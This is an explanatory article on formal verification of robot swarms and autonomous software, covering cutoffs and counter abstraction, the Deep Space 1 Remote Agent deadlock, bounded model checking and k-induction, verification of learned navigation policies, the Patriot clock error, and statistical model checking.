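A check of three robots would be much more useful if it also showed whether 30 or 300 were safe. In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every design, whether it is safe with any number of robots. One way to see why is to imagine a row of identical robots that each store one symbol and talk to their neighbours. Together they can imitate a computer with one memory cell per robot. Suppose they are programmed to crash if the computation finishes and to stop harmlessly if it runs out of memory. A computation that finishes needs only a limited amount of memory, so it causes a crash in every long enough row, while one that never finishes causes no crash in any row. An algorithm that could determine whether rows of every length are safe could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing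 proved impossible in 1936.

For some kinds of system the answer can still be easy. Suppose any number of identical carts use a crossing, and a waiting cart may enter only when no cart is crossing. If two of 300 carts could collide there, the same two could collide with the other 298 removed from the run, because removing carts leaves an empty crossing empty and so never blocks a move. If two carts on their own cannot collide, then, no larger number can either. The number of carts that is enough to check, here two, is called a cutoff. The argument fails if a cart may enter only when another cart signals to it, because the signalling cart might be one of those removed.

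In 1995 Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved cutoffs for identical processes arranged in a ring that interact only by passing a token to the next process. For claims about any two members, such as that they never occupy a shared room at the same time, checking a ring of four is enough to cover larger rings, because it includes both neighbours and pairs with another member between them on each side. The proof doesn't cover properties that count individual steps.

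Without such a proof, results from a small swarm can be misleading about larger ones. Dixon and colleagues pointed out that four robots running the alpha algorithm could split into two pairs and drive apart. Each robot would still have a neighbour, so the swarm would satisfy the property even though it had broken up. This can't happen with three robots, because any split leaves one robot alone. The property was therefore a good test of whether three robots stay together, but would be a poor one for 40.

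The verifier can also use a counter for each mode that records only "none", "one" or "two or more" robots. With three modes, this gives at most 27 abstract states, whatever the size of the swarm. When a robot leaves a mode that holds "two or more", the abstraction allows the count to become "one" or stay at "two or more". This over-approximation can cause false alarms. For example, the abstraction allows robots to keep leaving the resting mode forever with none returning, which is impossible in a finite swarm.

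Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, used counters to build a single abstract model for checking a property of swarms of any size. They tested the method on the alpha algorithm. In other work, which Dixon summarised in the slides, they calculated the minimum number of robots needed for a property that emerges only in a group, and used that bound in model checking. Such a property can be false for three robots and true for ten.

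### The robot with broken motors

All these methods assume that every robot follows the same rules. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined what happens when one or a few don't. Their swarm used an algorithm related to the alpha algorithm to stay together, move towards a beacon and surround it. They worked out how each of six faults in a robot would affect five behaviours of the swarm.

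Total power loss was the least harmful failure, because the robot becomes an obstacle and the others drive round it. A robot whose motors fail while its radio still works is much worse, because its neighbours continue to count it as part of the swarm. It can act as an anchor that slows the swarm or stops it from reaching the beacon. Six of the 30 combinations of fault and behaviour were serious, and all six involved anchoring. Three came from motor failure and three from the worst case of a control system failure, which leaves the robot unable to travel.

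Bjerknes and Winfield tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten small robots that signalled by infra-red instead of radio. They made one or two robots fail and measured how long the rest took to get away from them, running each case ten times.

| Failed robots | Mean time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass the same point) | 328 seconds |
| One, completely dead | 387 seconds |
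| Two, completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One, with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two, with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Even in the six runs that succeeded, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated that a swarm of 40 robots would have only a 50 per cent chance of working if each robot failed once in eight hours on average. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go to leave a broken robot behind, and more of its robots break in the meantime. The estimate is rough, because it extrapolates from ten robots and treats every failure as the anchoring kind. But it is evidence against the common belief that adding robots always makes a swarm more reliable, and against assuming that a successful check of a small swarm covers a large one.

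As long as any robot could break, a verifier can model a fault as another mode without giving up symmetry. With 100 robots, adding a "motors dead, radio working" mode to the three earlier ones raises the number of count lists from 5,151 to 176,851, which is still small. But a verifier who adds only a "failed" mode, in which robots drop out of the swarm, has modelled the harmless fault and left out the robot with dead motors and a working radio, which can anchor the swarm. By 2020, researchers had developed methods for injecting faults into models of swarms of any size whose robots behave partly at random.

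Robots that differ from the start need separate counts. If 50 of the 100 robots have slower motors, each group of 50 has 1,326 possible count lists, so together they have about 1.76 million combinations. If every robot is different, no symmetry remains and the number of states returns to 3^100.

None of this helps with a fault that nobody has thought of. Winfield and Nembrini noted that no formal method exists for identifying hazards, so engineers have to brainstorm a list. Robots can instead look for faults while they work. In Millard's thesis, each robot simulated its neighbours and compared the prediction with what they did. A large difference counted as a fault, even if no engineer had listed it. Detection therefore depends on how accurately the simulation predicts how a healthy neighbour behaves.

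## 1997 to 1999: The spacecraft agent that deadlocked after part of it had been checked

The methods for merging states and for treating robots as interchangeable come with theorems about which errors survive the simplification. In 1997 a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of a spacecraft's control software using a model they had simplified by hand, without such a theorem. They found five errors. Two years later the software froze in space because of the same kind of error in a part they had not checked. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, is the main account of both the check and the failure.

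The Remote Agent was software that NASA tested on its probe Deep Space 1. Operators usually send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals, such as photographing asteroids and running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. A planner turned the goals into a plan, a program called the executive carried it out, and a third component diagnosed faults.

The executive ran many tasks at once, and two tasks could require opposite conditions, such as the camera being on and the camera being off. Before bringing about a condition like "camera on", a task had to lock it in a table. A separate database recorded which conditions held on board. If a locked condition failed, a background process called the daemon had to detect the mismatch between the table and the database and interrupt the tasks that relied on the condition. The daemon slept until the table or the database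 changed.

### Searching every order of events

Tasks that share a processor take turns, and the programmer doesn't control when the processor switches between them. The same test can therefore pass a thousand times and then fail. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a tester sees only those that occur during the tests.

The group used SPIN, a model checker that Gerard Holzmann developed at Bell Labs, to search all of them. Glück and Holzmann explain how it works in *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification* (2002). A state records each process's position in its program, the value of every variable and the contents of every message queue. From each state, SPIN tries a step of every process that can move. Many orders differ only in which of two unrelated steps comes first, for example when two tasks each update a private variable. SPIN groups such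 orders and follows one from each group, a technique called partial-order reduction. This hides no violation, because the orders in a group either all satisfy the property or all violate it.

SPIN also needs a model of whatever supplies the system's input. To check a telephone exchange, an engineer can add a process that lifts the receiver, puts it down and dials in any order. This process is an over-approximation of the caller because it can do everything a caller can do, as well as things no caller can do, such as lifting the receiver twice in a row.

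The group turned about 3,000 lines of the executive's Lisp code into a 500-line model. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and included only a few tasks and conditions. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks and checking it took about one week. SPIN typically explored 3,000 to 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds.

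SPIN checked two properties. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must eventually stop. SPIN found one error that violated the lock rule and three that violated the stopping rule. A fifth error only made the program run some code twice. In the lock error, the daemon could interrupt a task just as it was about to release a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected everything except the release against such interruptions.

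### The event that nobody heard

One of the errors that violated the stopping rule later became important. The programmers had foreseen that something might change while the daemon was busy, so they gave each kind of event a counter that went up whenever the event occurred. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counters with a total it had stored earlier. SPIN found the following run:

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds that they agree.
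2. It compares the counters with its stored total. They match, so it decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a locked condition fails. The counter goes up and a signal goes out, but the signal wakes only processes that are already asleep.
4. The daemon goes to sleep without looking at the counter again.

The tasks that rely on the failed condition keep running, and the daemon sleeps until a later event wakes it. If no such event occurs, the tasks are never notified of the failure. The group suggested putting the comparison and the decision to sleep in a critical section, which is code during which the processor may not switch to another task.

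### One day in control

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, the team noticed at about 7 a.m. the next day that the agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the team stopped the experiment after gathering data.

Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The first had checked its event counter and found no change, but the second task's signal arrived after that check, just before the first task went to sleep. The first task missed the signal, and the second then waited for a reply that never came. This was the same error as the daemon's, but here only the missed signal could have woken the first task, so both tasks were stuck permanently.

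The error had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a team member said there had been about 3,000 runs on Earth. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of deadlock, the chance of 3,000 runs without one would be only about 5 per cent. Either the team was very unlucky in flight, or the timing in space differed from the timing on the ground. Havelund and colleagues point to the timing, since small changes in a computer's operating environment can alter the order in which tasks run.

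The team quickly wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had been tested too little. They instead approved a new six-hour run with the faulty code, partly because the deadlock had been rare in ground tests. That was weak evidence, since the team had failed to predict the first deadlock from the same tests. The team also prepared a procedure in case the deadlock happened again. It did not recur, and the run completed the experiment's remaining objectives.

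In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain that they designed their tests mainly to exercise the agent's descriptions of the spacecraft. They expected these tests to also exercise the general-purpose programs that used the descriptions. That was reasonable for code that had run unchanged for years, but the executive also contained newer code. Their report recommended formal methods for the general-purpose programs, partly because later missions could reuse the programs and share the cost.

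### A weekend reconstruction

On the Friday after the failure, the Ames group obtained the executive's source code and tried to find the error before the flight team returned on Monday. They knew only that the flight team had already identified the error and that it involved messages exchanged between a planner process and an executive process.

They split into two teams. One read the code and extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious. The whole subsystem had 10,000 lines, according to Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*. The other team received the extract on Saturday, without being told where the suspected error was, and had a model ready by Sunday morning. They wrote it in Java and translated it for SPIN with their own new tool, Java PathFinder. SPIN reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

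The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected error. It is weaker evidence that a model checker would have found the error without human guidance, because people had already narrowed the search to 700 lines. Members of both teams had also recognised the pattern from 1997, which Havelund and colleagues say helped greatly.

### What the 1997 check had left out

In 1997 the group found the same kind of error as the one that later occurred in flight, but in another part of the executive. Slides by one of its members, Pecheur, in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, therefore overstate the result with the line "V&V found it... two years ago!", where V&V stands for verification and validation. After the 1997 check ended, a programmer wrote the code that failed in flight, so the error was outside the scope of the check, and even a perfect abstraction of the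 1997 code could not have revealed it. The group had not gone on to check the rest of the executive because its job was to evaluate the method, not to verify the whole agent, and it lacked the resources to do so. Still, the 1997 result described a recognisable mistake, and a review of later code for the same pattern might have caught the flight error.

Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, gave a different explanation in an interview, CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*. He remembered a formal proof that programs in his language could not deadlock as long as programmers used only the language's own constructs. One programmer could not see how to do what he needed with those constructs, so he called a lower-level Lisp function instead. Garret blamed himself for not explaining the rule.

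Parts of Garret's account don't match the documents from the time. He recalled that the team freed the stuck program and let it finish, but Nayak and colleagues wrote that they stopped the experiment. Havelund and colleagues describe a search that found errors and don't mention a proof that deadlock was impossible. Garret may well be right about the function call, though. If so, the guarantee depended on a rule that nothing enforced, whereas Murφ rejects any model that breaks its rule for scalarsets.

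### What simplifying by hand could have hidden

Although the abstraction did not cause the failure in flight, Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that it may have removed other errors from the model. They made most of their simplifications informally, without proving that the model would keep the errors in the Lisp code. All the errors they found in the model were also in the code, so the model raised no false alarms, but it could still have missed errors.

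A model with only a few tasks can hide a fault that needs more of them, just as a check of a small swarm can. Merging steps can also hide a fault. If the group had modelled the daemon's comparison and its decision to sleep as a single step, no event could have come between them, and the model would not have contained the error. The suggested repair combines the same two steps in the program, so the model would already have included the repair.

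A shortcut in the Java model of the flight error shows the risk more precisely. The real event counter can rise without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states, so the group made it count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. If a task has stored the value 0 and three events arrive before it checks again, the real counter is at 3 and the task detects a change and continues, but the model's counter is back at 0 and the task goes to sleep.

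This adds a run that the program doesn't have, which can cause a false alarm. It also removes the real run in which the task carries on, which hides any later error in that run. Three events may never arrive that close together in this program, because each task spends much of its time waiting for the other. But the group had not proved this, so they called the shortcut an informal abstraction.

They also built a tool that could replace the counter soundly, using predicate abstraction. It replaced the numbers with comparisons, such as whether a task's stored number equals the counter. If the two are equal and an event arrives, they become unequal. If they are unequal, this comparison alone doesn't determine whether the next event will make them equal, so the tool allows both outcomes. The abstraction therefore always includes the run in which the task carries on. The user can reduce false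 alarms by adding a comparison of which number is larger. If the stored number is below the counter, another event widens the gap, so they stay unequal.

The tool's guarantee does not cover the group's hand translation of the program from Lisp to Java, so a mistake in that translation could still have hidden an error.

### Checking the code itself

Building models was slow, so the group developed tools that start from a program's source code. The first Java PathFinder translated Java into SPIN's modelling language. The second version, which Lowry describes, runs compiled Java programs on its own virtual machine and explores their states directly. Lowry reports that these and related tools raised the amount of code one person could analyse in a day from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002. The group still had to simplify programs, but mostly used over-approximations.

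Glück and Holzmann also wanted to avoid separate models because building one can take weeks, and by then the programmers have changed the code. The programmers may then dismiss any error found with the model, assuming they have already fixed it. A tool that extracts the model automatically can repeat the check after each change, so it could also cover code added later, as some of the executive's code was.

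They tried this approach on other software from Deep Space 1, written in C. One module, with about 5,200 lines of code excluding header files, prepared data for transmission to Earth. It had a known fault, in which a command to delete old data could get lost if a message queue was full. SPIN found this within seconds, along with another problem, in which a steady stream of urgent messages could postpone the deletion forever.

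Glück and Holzmann found an error resembling the Remote Agent's in a module that ran sequences of commands. The module rejects an order to start a sequence that is already running, but it makes this check in one task and carries out orders in another. If an order to restart a sequence immediately follows an order to stop it, the sequence may still be running when the module checks the restart order. The module then rejects the restart and carries out the stop, and the sequence stays off. Glück and Holzmann thought the spacecraft's fault protection might issue such a pair of orders if a second, more serious fault appeared during a recovery.

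Glück and Holzmann had planned to extract detailed models from the C code for these checks, but they found the errors before they needed such models. SPIN called the existing C procedures and ran each one from beginning to end as a single step. They noted that a more detailed model might reveal more errors. This setup would have missed the Remote Agent's deadlock if the comparison and the decision to sleep had been inside one such procedure.

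## 1999 to 2023: Checking every behaviour up to a fixed number of steps

SPIN could search the Remote Agent model completely because people had first removed most of the program's detail. Bounded model checking can keep more detail because it limits the length of the runs instead. The verifier picks a number k and checks whether any run reaches a bad state within k steps. This is an under-approximation, so even if the search finds no bad state, the system may still reach one on step k + 1.

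### A formula for every run of k steps

In the 1990s, model checkers for chips stored whole sets of states as compact diagrams called BDDs. This let them handle more than 10^20 states, but for some designs the diagrams outgrew the computer's memory. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues replaced the diagrams with a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none.

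The formula describes a run of k steps that ends in a bad state. Biere and Kröning (2018), in *SAT-Based Model Checking*, write it in this form:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". I(s₀) is true if s₀ is a starting state, T(s, t) is true if the model has a transition from s to t, and P(s) is true if s is safe. The verifier tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the first error it finds is one of the shortest.

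Take the cart that brakes too late, only when its distance d to the wall is 5 or less. It starts at d = 6 or more. Unrolling its behaviour for three steps gives these conditions:

- Start: d₀ ≥ 6.
- Step 1: d₁ = d₀ − v₁. If d₀ ≥ 6, the new speed v₁ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Otherwise it is v₀ − 1, or 0 if the cart has already stopped.
- Step 2: d₂ = d₁ − v₂, where v₂ follows from d₁ and v₁ by the same rule.
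- Step 3: d₃ = d₂ − v₃, where v₃ follows from d₂ and v₂ by the same rule.
- Crash: d₃ ≤ 0.

The solver represents each number by a few true-or-false digits. It guesses a value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose it guesses v₁ = 2, so that d₁ is at least 4. If d₁ is 4 or 5, the cart brakes to speed 1 and then stops, well short of the wall. If d₁ is 6 or more, d₂ is at least 3, and the third step is too short to reach the wall. Both cases contradict the last condition, so the solver adds "v₁ is not 2" to the formula so that it doesn't try that value again. With v₁ = 3 and d₀ = 6, it finds a crash in which the distances are 6, 3, 1 and 0. Solvers are fast largely because rejecting one guess can rule out every combination of the variables still undecided, which is 2^100 combinations if there are 100 such variables.

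To check a liveness property, the verifier replaces the crash in the formula with a loop. The formula then requires that the last state repeats an earlier one and that the desired event has not happened along the way. In 1999 Biere and colleagues tried this on a circuit that gives users exclusive access to a shared resource. They removed some of the assumptions that every part of the circuit eventually acts, so that a user could wait forever. With 15 users, the solvers found such a loop within about a second, while a model checker using BDDs took 1,429 seconds.

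### Turning a bounded search into a proof

The careful cart in the corridor of 100 cells passes through its 37 states in 36 steps and then stands still. A search of all runs up to 36 steps therefore covers everything the cart can do, and if it finds no violation, that proves there is none. Verifiers call such a number a completeness threshold. For a property like "the cart never hits the wall", it is the number of steps needed to reach the state furthest from the start.

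Biere and Kröning note that finding the smallest threshold is as hard as the original model-checking problem, so verifiers settle for a larger number that is easier to calculate. One option is the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, but this can be far too large. If a model has a million states and can jump from any state to any other, one step is enough to reach them all, but a run without repetition can last for almost a million steps. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes an analysis of chip designs in which many had thresholds as low as 20. Counters can make the threshold much larger. A counter with 24 binary digits needs few parts but takes 16,777,215 steps to get from zero to its highest value.

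Many loops in ordinary software can repeat only a limited number of times, and tools such as CBMC, which checks C programs, can make use of this. The tool copies the loop's body k times and uses a solver to check whether any run of the program could need more than k repetitions. If none could, the copies cover every run. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger k. This method suits safety-critical programs that must finish within a fixed time, including the calculation that a robot's controller makes at each step. It doesn't work for the outer loop that repeats this calculation for as long as the robot is switched on, because the number of repetitions has no limit.

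Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described a method that covers runs of any length, now known as k-induction. It uses two formulas, in which ∨ means "or". The base case looks for an unsafe state among the first k states of a run:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ₋₁))

The induction step looks for k safe states in a row followed by an unsafe one. These states can be anywhere in the model, even where no run from the start would lead:

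P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

If neither formula has a solution, every reachable state is safe. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction.

Suppose the careful cart starts at d = 7 or more, brakes whenever d is 6 or less, and has a top speed of 2. The property P is that d is above 0. Ordinary induction fails because a cart at d = 1 and speed 2 satisfies P but then brakes to speed 1 and hits the wall. The cart never reaches that state, but the formula for the induction step doesn't exclude it.

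With k = 2, the solver also has to find a safe state one step earlier. To arrive at d = 1 with speed 2, the cart must have been at d = 3. It was already braking there, so its speed must have been 3, which is above the limit. No other safe state leads to a crash in one step, so the induction step has no solution. d is at least 7 at the start and at least 5 after one step, so the base case has no solution either, and the proof is complete.

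If the top speed is 3, proving the property by k-induction requires k = 3. The earlier proof for this cart took one step, but someone had to think of the predicate d > v(v − 1)/2. With k-induction, the solver examines longer runs instead of relying on that predicate.

The induction step fails for some safe models whatever k is. Suppose a model contains a state that the cart never reaches, but in which it could wait for any length of time and then hit the wall. For every k, the solver can find k safe states followed by a crash. Sheeran and colleagues therefore required all the states in the run to differ, which guarantees an answer for every finite model if the solver has enough time. This adds work because the solver must compare every pair of states, about 5,000 pairs for 100 steps. Most of their examples needed only a small k, but they expected some systems to be too deep for the method.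 Their tool, Lucifer, checked programs in Lustre, a language for control software, and a large aerospace company was evaluating it for its control programs.

Later methods avoid long formulas. One of them, IC3, sends the solver thousands of short queries per second, each about one step. Biere and Kröning describe it as the most efficient single method, as of 2013, for proving properties of hardware.

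### How deep the known errors are

Many users never attempt a proof. According to Biere and Kröning, companies commonly run a bounded search for a set time or up to a preset limit. The argument for this is that many errors appear within a few dozen steps. In 2003 Biere and colleagues gathered evidence from three companies.

| Company | Designs | Depth in steps | Result with a satisfiability solver |
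|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13 hardware designs with known bugs | 5 to 38 | Solved all 13, the slowest in about six minutes |
| Intel | 17 circuits | 5 to 60 | Solved 14 |
| Compaq | Memory system of an Alpha processor, 8 searches | 25 to 144 | Solved all 8, the deepest in three hours |

Intel's older tool, which used BDDs, solved only ten of the 17 circuits. This is good evidence that bounded search finds real errors that other methods miss, but weaker evidence that most errors are shallow, because such a collection contains only errors that someone has already found. The three circuits that Intel's solver could not solve were the three deepest. Biere and colleagues put the usual limit at about 80 steps, so these tests would not have revealed errors at step 10,000 even if there were many.

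The argument is most convincing for timing errors. The Remote Agent's deadlock needed only one signal at the wrong moment. But the steps in the table are clock cycles of a chip. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, 80 steps of one decision each cover only eight seconds.

### What an agent knows

Penczek and Lomuscio (2003) extended bounded model checking to claims about what agents know. In their framework, a robot knows that a crossing is empty if the crossing is empty in every reachable state that looks the same to the robot as the current one. They applied the method to the attacking generals, a standard problem in which two armies must attack together but can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

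A bounded search is well suited to showing that the robot does not know the crossing is empty. It needs to find only one state within k steps that looks the same to the robot as its current state but has a cart in the crossing. Showing that the robot does know is harder, because it requires checking every reachable state. If a verifier checked only the first ten steps, and the first such state came at step 12, the robot would seem to know the crossing was empty when it didn't. The method avoids this mistake by searching only for examples, such as a state that shows the robot doesn't know.

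In *From bounded to unbounded model checking for temporal epistemic logic* (2004), Kacprzak, Lomuscio and Penczek explained the drawback of this restriction. A security engineer might want to prove that the members of a group will always share the knowledge that a secret key is valid. A bounded search can prove this only by covering the whole model, which removes the main advantage of bounding the search. They proposed an unbounded method for such claims.

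### 780 policies for one small robot

Two decades later, *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar approach to learned policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small robot that had to reach a target without a map. Seven laser sensors, 30 degrees apart, measured the distance to obstacles up to a metre away. A neural network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons received these readings and the target's direction and distance, then chose to move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. The researchers trained policies with three algorithms and kept 260 from each, all with a success rate of at least 96 per cent during training.

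They then used Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to run six queries on each policy, 4,680 in total. Three queries searched for sensor readings that would make the robot drive, in a single step, into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right, although it had room to turn away. The other three searched for ways the robot could turn on the spot forever, by alternating left and right, always turning left or always turning right.

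The researchers had no map from which to calculate the robot's next readings, so they matched the spacing of the sensors to the turning angle. After a turn, six of the seven readings shift by one sensor, and only one is new. A left turn followed by a right turn restores the original readings. The policies had no memory and made no random choices, so the robot would then repeat the two turns forever. Two steps are therefore enough to demonstrate an endless loop, and a full circle takes 12 steps.

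| Result | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that could collide in one step | 260 of 260 | 256 of 260 | 236 of 260 |
| Policies that could alternate left and right forever | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 260 |
| Full-circle queries that found a loop, out of those answered | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |

Of the 780 policies, 752 could collide and 778 failed at least one of the six checks. Both policies that passed all six were trained with the PPO algorithm. One of them needed an obstacle to be twice as far away as the other policy did before it would move forward. Amir and colleagues point out that such caution can stop a robot from reaching a target close to an obstacle.

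Many policies can have high success rates in training and still fail verification, because the solver looks for any sensor readings that cause a failure, however rare. The results don't show how often a robot would crash, and some of the readings may never occur in a particular building. But the researchers confirmed on a real robot that policies which failed the checks were flawed. Small changes could hide the flaws. In one simulation the robot turned left and right forever, but an extra obstacle 30 degrees to its left broke the loop and it reached the target. A faster search method, which follows the network's gradients towards a failure, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found.

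The one-step limit hides less here than it might seem to. The collision queries allow any readings that fit the description, wherever the robot has been before, so a policy that passes will not make that mistake at any point in a run, just as in ordinary induction. The three loop queries cover every endless loop on the spot, because while the robot turns on the spot among stationary obstacles, its heading alone determines its next turn. If it ever reverses, it returns to the heading it has just left, makes the same turn as before, and alternates forever. Otherwise, it goes round in full circles.

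They don't cover a robot that keeps moving but gets nowhere, for example by circling a pillar. Amir and colleagues wanted to check that the robot makes progress towards its target, but found this hard to express without a map. They left moving obstacles and policies with random choices to future work.

Longer runs also took much more time to check, even for such a small network. Single-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and 12-step queries hours. About 29 per cent of the 12-step queries reached the 12-hour limit without an answer. A result also applies only to the version of the policy that the researchers checked. They counted 21 cases in which a DDQN policy that had avoided full circles lost this property after further training, compared with one case for PPO.

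Later work on neural controllers has continued to use short time limits, as when researchers verified a racing car's behaviour over seven seconds, though others have looked for proofs without a time limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which only looks for errors and guarantees nothing if it finds none. By this definition, a bounded search without a completeness threshold or an induction proof is only falsification for runs longer than its limit.

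### Errors that take longer than the search

A search limited to a fixed number of steps can miss a fault that appears only when a resource runs out. Suppose a robot's message queue holds 1,000 messages and gains one per step. If the robot loses a command when the queue is full, as happened in the Deep Space 1 module that prepared data for transmission, a search of 80 steps will not find the fault. A verifier can shrink the queue in the model to three places, but then needs a reason to believe that a short queue behaves like a long one.

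The search can also miss a failure to make progress, even if the robot does nothing. If the state includes a clock, a robot stuck in a corner enters a new state at every tick, so the solver finds no loop until the clock returns to zero. In 1999 Biere and colleagues could only partly check the correct version of their circuit for shared access, because they had no upper limit on the length of a counterexample. They ruled out only counterexamples of 5 and 10 steps.

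Slow drift can be equally hard to find. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery had been running for over 100 hours, and an error in its calculation of time had grown until the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.

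The battery's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, so the computer stored a slightly smaller number. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored number was too small by about one part in a million, or about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had reached 0.3433 seconds and the area the radar searched had shifted by 687 metres.

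Skeel explains that this error alone should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the recorded times of both pulses are wrong by nearly the same amount, the difference is almost exact. But when programmers adapted the 20-year-old software to faster missiles, they added a more accurate conversion. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, and they missed at least one. The program therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

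Bounded model checking didn't exist yet, and GAO mentions no attempt at a formal proof, so this was not a failed verification. But the case shows how much a bound could hide. If each tick is one step, a search of 80 steps covers eight seconds, during which the radar's search area shifts by about 1.5 centimetres. The battery would lose its target only after about 20 hours, or 720,000 steps.

A verifier could make the error appear in a few steps by letting the clock start at any value, much as Amir and colleagues allowed any sensor readings. The solver would then report a failure with the clock at, say, 30 hours, and someone would have to decide whether a Patriot battery could run for that long. In 1991 the people responsible for the Patriot would probably have said no, because the army had intended the battery to operate for only a few hours at each site. On 11 February, Israeli data showed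 that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours, but army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long.

They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Switching the battery off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

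## 2002 to 2026: Estimating the chance of failure from random runs

Statistical model checking uses a simulator to generate random runs and estimates from them how likely the system is to violate the property. It checks only some of the possible runs, whereas bounded model checking covers every run up to a fixed number of steps. Both methods are under-approximations, but statistical model checking can bound the probability of the crashes it misses, provided the simulator draws its runs with the right probabilities.

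### Calculating the chance exactly

Suppose the corridor floor is wet and each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1, leaving the cart's speed unchanged. The cart is moving at speed 3 and its distance d to the wall is 4, which is just enough room to stop if the brakes work every time.

Exact probabilistic model checking calculates the chance of a crash from each state by averaging the chances from the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. At d = 1 and speed 1, the cart crashes only if the brakes fail, so the chance is 0.1. At d = 2 and speed 2, it crashes at once if the brakes fail and otherwise moves to d = 1 at speed 1, so the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. At d = 4 and speed 3, a brake failure carries the cart to d = 1 at speed 3, where it can no longer stop in time, so the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

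A model like this, in which chance alone decides each next state, is a Markov chain. The calculation needs a value for every state, so state explosion limits it. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10^10 states, but tools can handle models of that size only if the models are very regular.

### Estimating it from runs

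A simulator needs to keep only the current state in memory. The *Statistical Model Checking* page of the PRISM model checker's manual explains that a simulator can generate runs directly from the model's description, without building the whole model. Hérault et al. (2004) used this approach to estimate probabilities with a tool called APMC. They checked a randomised solution, with 500 philosophers, to the dining philosophers problem, in which neighbours at a table must share forks.

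The estimate is simply the fraction of runs that violate the property. A bound that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the number of runs needed. The chance that the fraction from n runs differs from the true probability by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable chance of error δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n is 18,445. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases n only to 26,492, but reducing the error to 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence takes 1.84 million runs. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so the method can handle models that are far too large for exact checking.

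An error of 0.01 is small for the cart on the wet floor, whose chance of crashing is 0.271. But it is too large to distinguish a robot that fails once in 1,000 trips from one that fails once in a million, because both estimates will be close to zero.

### Testing against a threshold

Engineers often need to know only whether a robot is reliable enough, and checking this can take far fewer runs than estimating its chance of failure. Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, used the statistician Abraham Wald's test, in which the results so far determine after each run whether to stop or continue.

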